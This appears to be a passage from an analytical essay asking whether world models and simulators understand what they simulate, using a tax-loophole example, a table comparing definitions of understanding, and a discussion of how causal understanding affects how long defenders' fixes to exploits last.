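**Can the simulator identify the change that would close the loophole?** Lowering the limit only forces the owner to use more companies. Applying the limit to the combined deductions of all companies with the same owner would close the loophole. The assessor should include among the options some changes that sound relevant but make no difference, such as raising the fine for returns above the limit, and then check the simulator's answers in the real system or an exact copy.

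Blind search can also find the answer to this question, by applying each possible change and rerunning the exploit. With 1,000 possible changes to single rules, that takes up to 1,000 runs. If closing the loophole requires two changes, there are 499,500 pairs to try. A system that identifies the right pair after a handful of runs has almost certainly represented something about how the exploit works.

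A language model's training data may cover splitting income between companies and the laws that prevent it, so the assessor should use rules that are invented or newer than that data. The assessor should also test several kinds of change, since a system may handle a new limit but not a new kind of inspector. A system that adapted well to every kind of change would come close to meeting Richens and Everitt's conditions, and would then have to contain an approximate causal model.

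Current world models would probably do badly on many such tests. In WorldFailBench, they usually underestimated the effect of small changes on a robot's success, even though the rules stayed the same.

### Definitions and danger

Whether a simulator understands its target depends on which of these standards one adopts. The table applies them to a simulator that predicts its target accurately.

| Standard for understanding | Exact copy of a program | Hand-built simulator | World model |
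|---|---|---|---|
| Allows an agent to test actions without performing them (Craik) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers questions about changed rules (Woodward) | Yes, if someone edits the code | Yes, if someone edits the rules | Only if its data or design covers such changes |
| Identifies the reason behind the steps (Gupta and Pruthi) | No | No, though its authors may | Possibly, but accuracy doesn't show it |

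Craik's standard seems too weak, since a copied file would meet it. The last standard excludes much of the knowledge people use competently, such as a driver's knowledge of a car. Woodward's seems the most useful here because an assessor can test whether a simulator meets it, but a simulator may meet it for some kinds of change and not others. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise recommends judging a model's internal state by whether it helps with control, explanation and causal intervention, and warns that a model that generates realistic video may still be an unreliable simulator.

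Defenders of the cost argument can save it by defining understanding broadly. If every accurate world model counts as understanding, then finding a dangerous exploit of an expensive system still requires understanding or some other substitute for trials. But the claim is no longer reassuring, because anyone with enough of the right records and computing power could gain that understanding by training a model.

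An exploit does the same damage whether or not anything understands it, so the first question is whether it works outside the simulator. A blind search can find a working plan if the simulator is accurate. A plan can fail because of a single wrong threshold, even if the system that produced it has an excellent explanation of how banks operate.

Understanding matters more after the first successful exploit. If a bank closes a loophole that a blind search found, the searcher has to update the simulator and search again. A system with a good causal model of the bank could work out a variation as soon as it learned of the new rule, perhaps without more real trials. Defenders should therefore test for understanding, whatever they call it, because it affects how long a fix will last.
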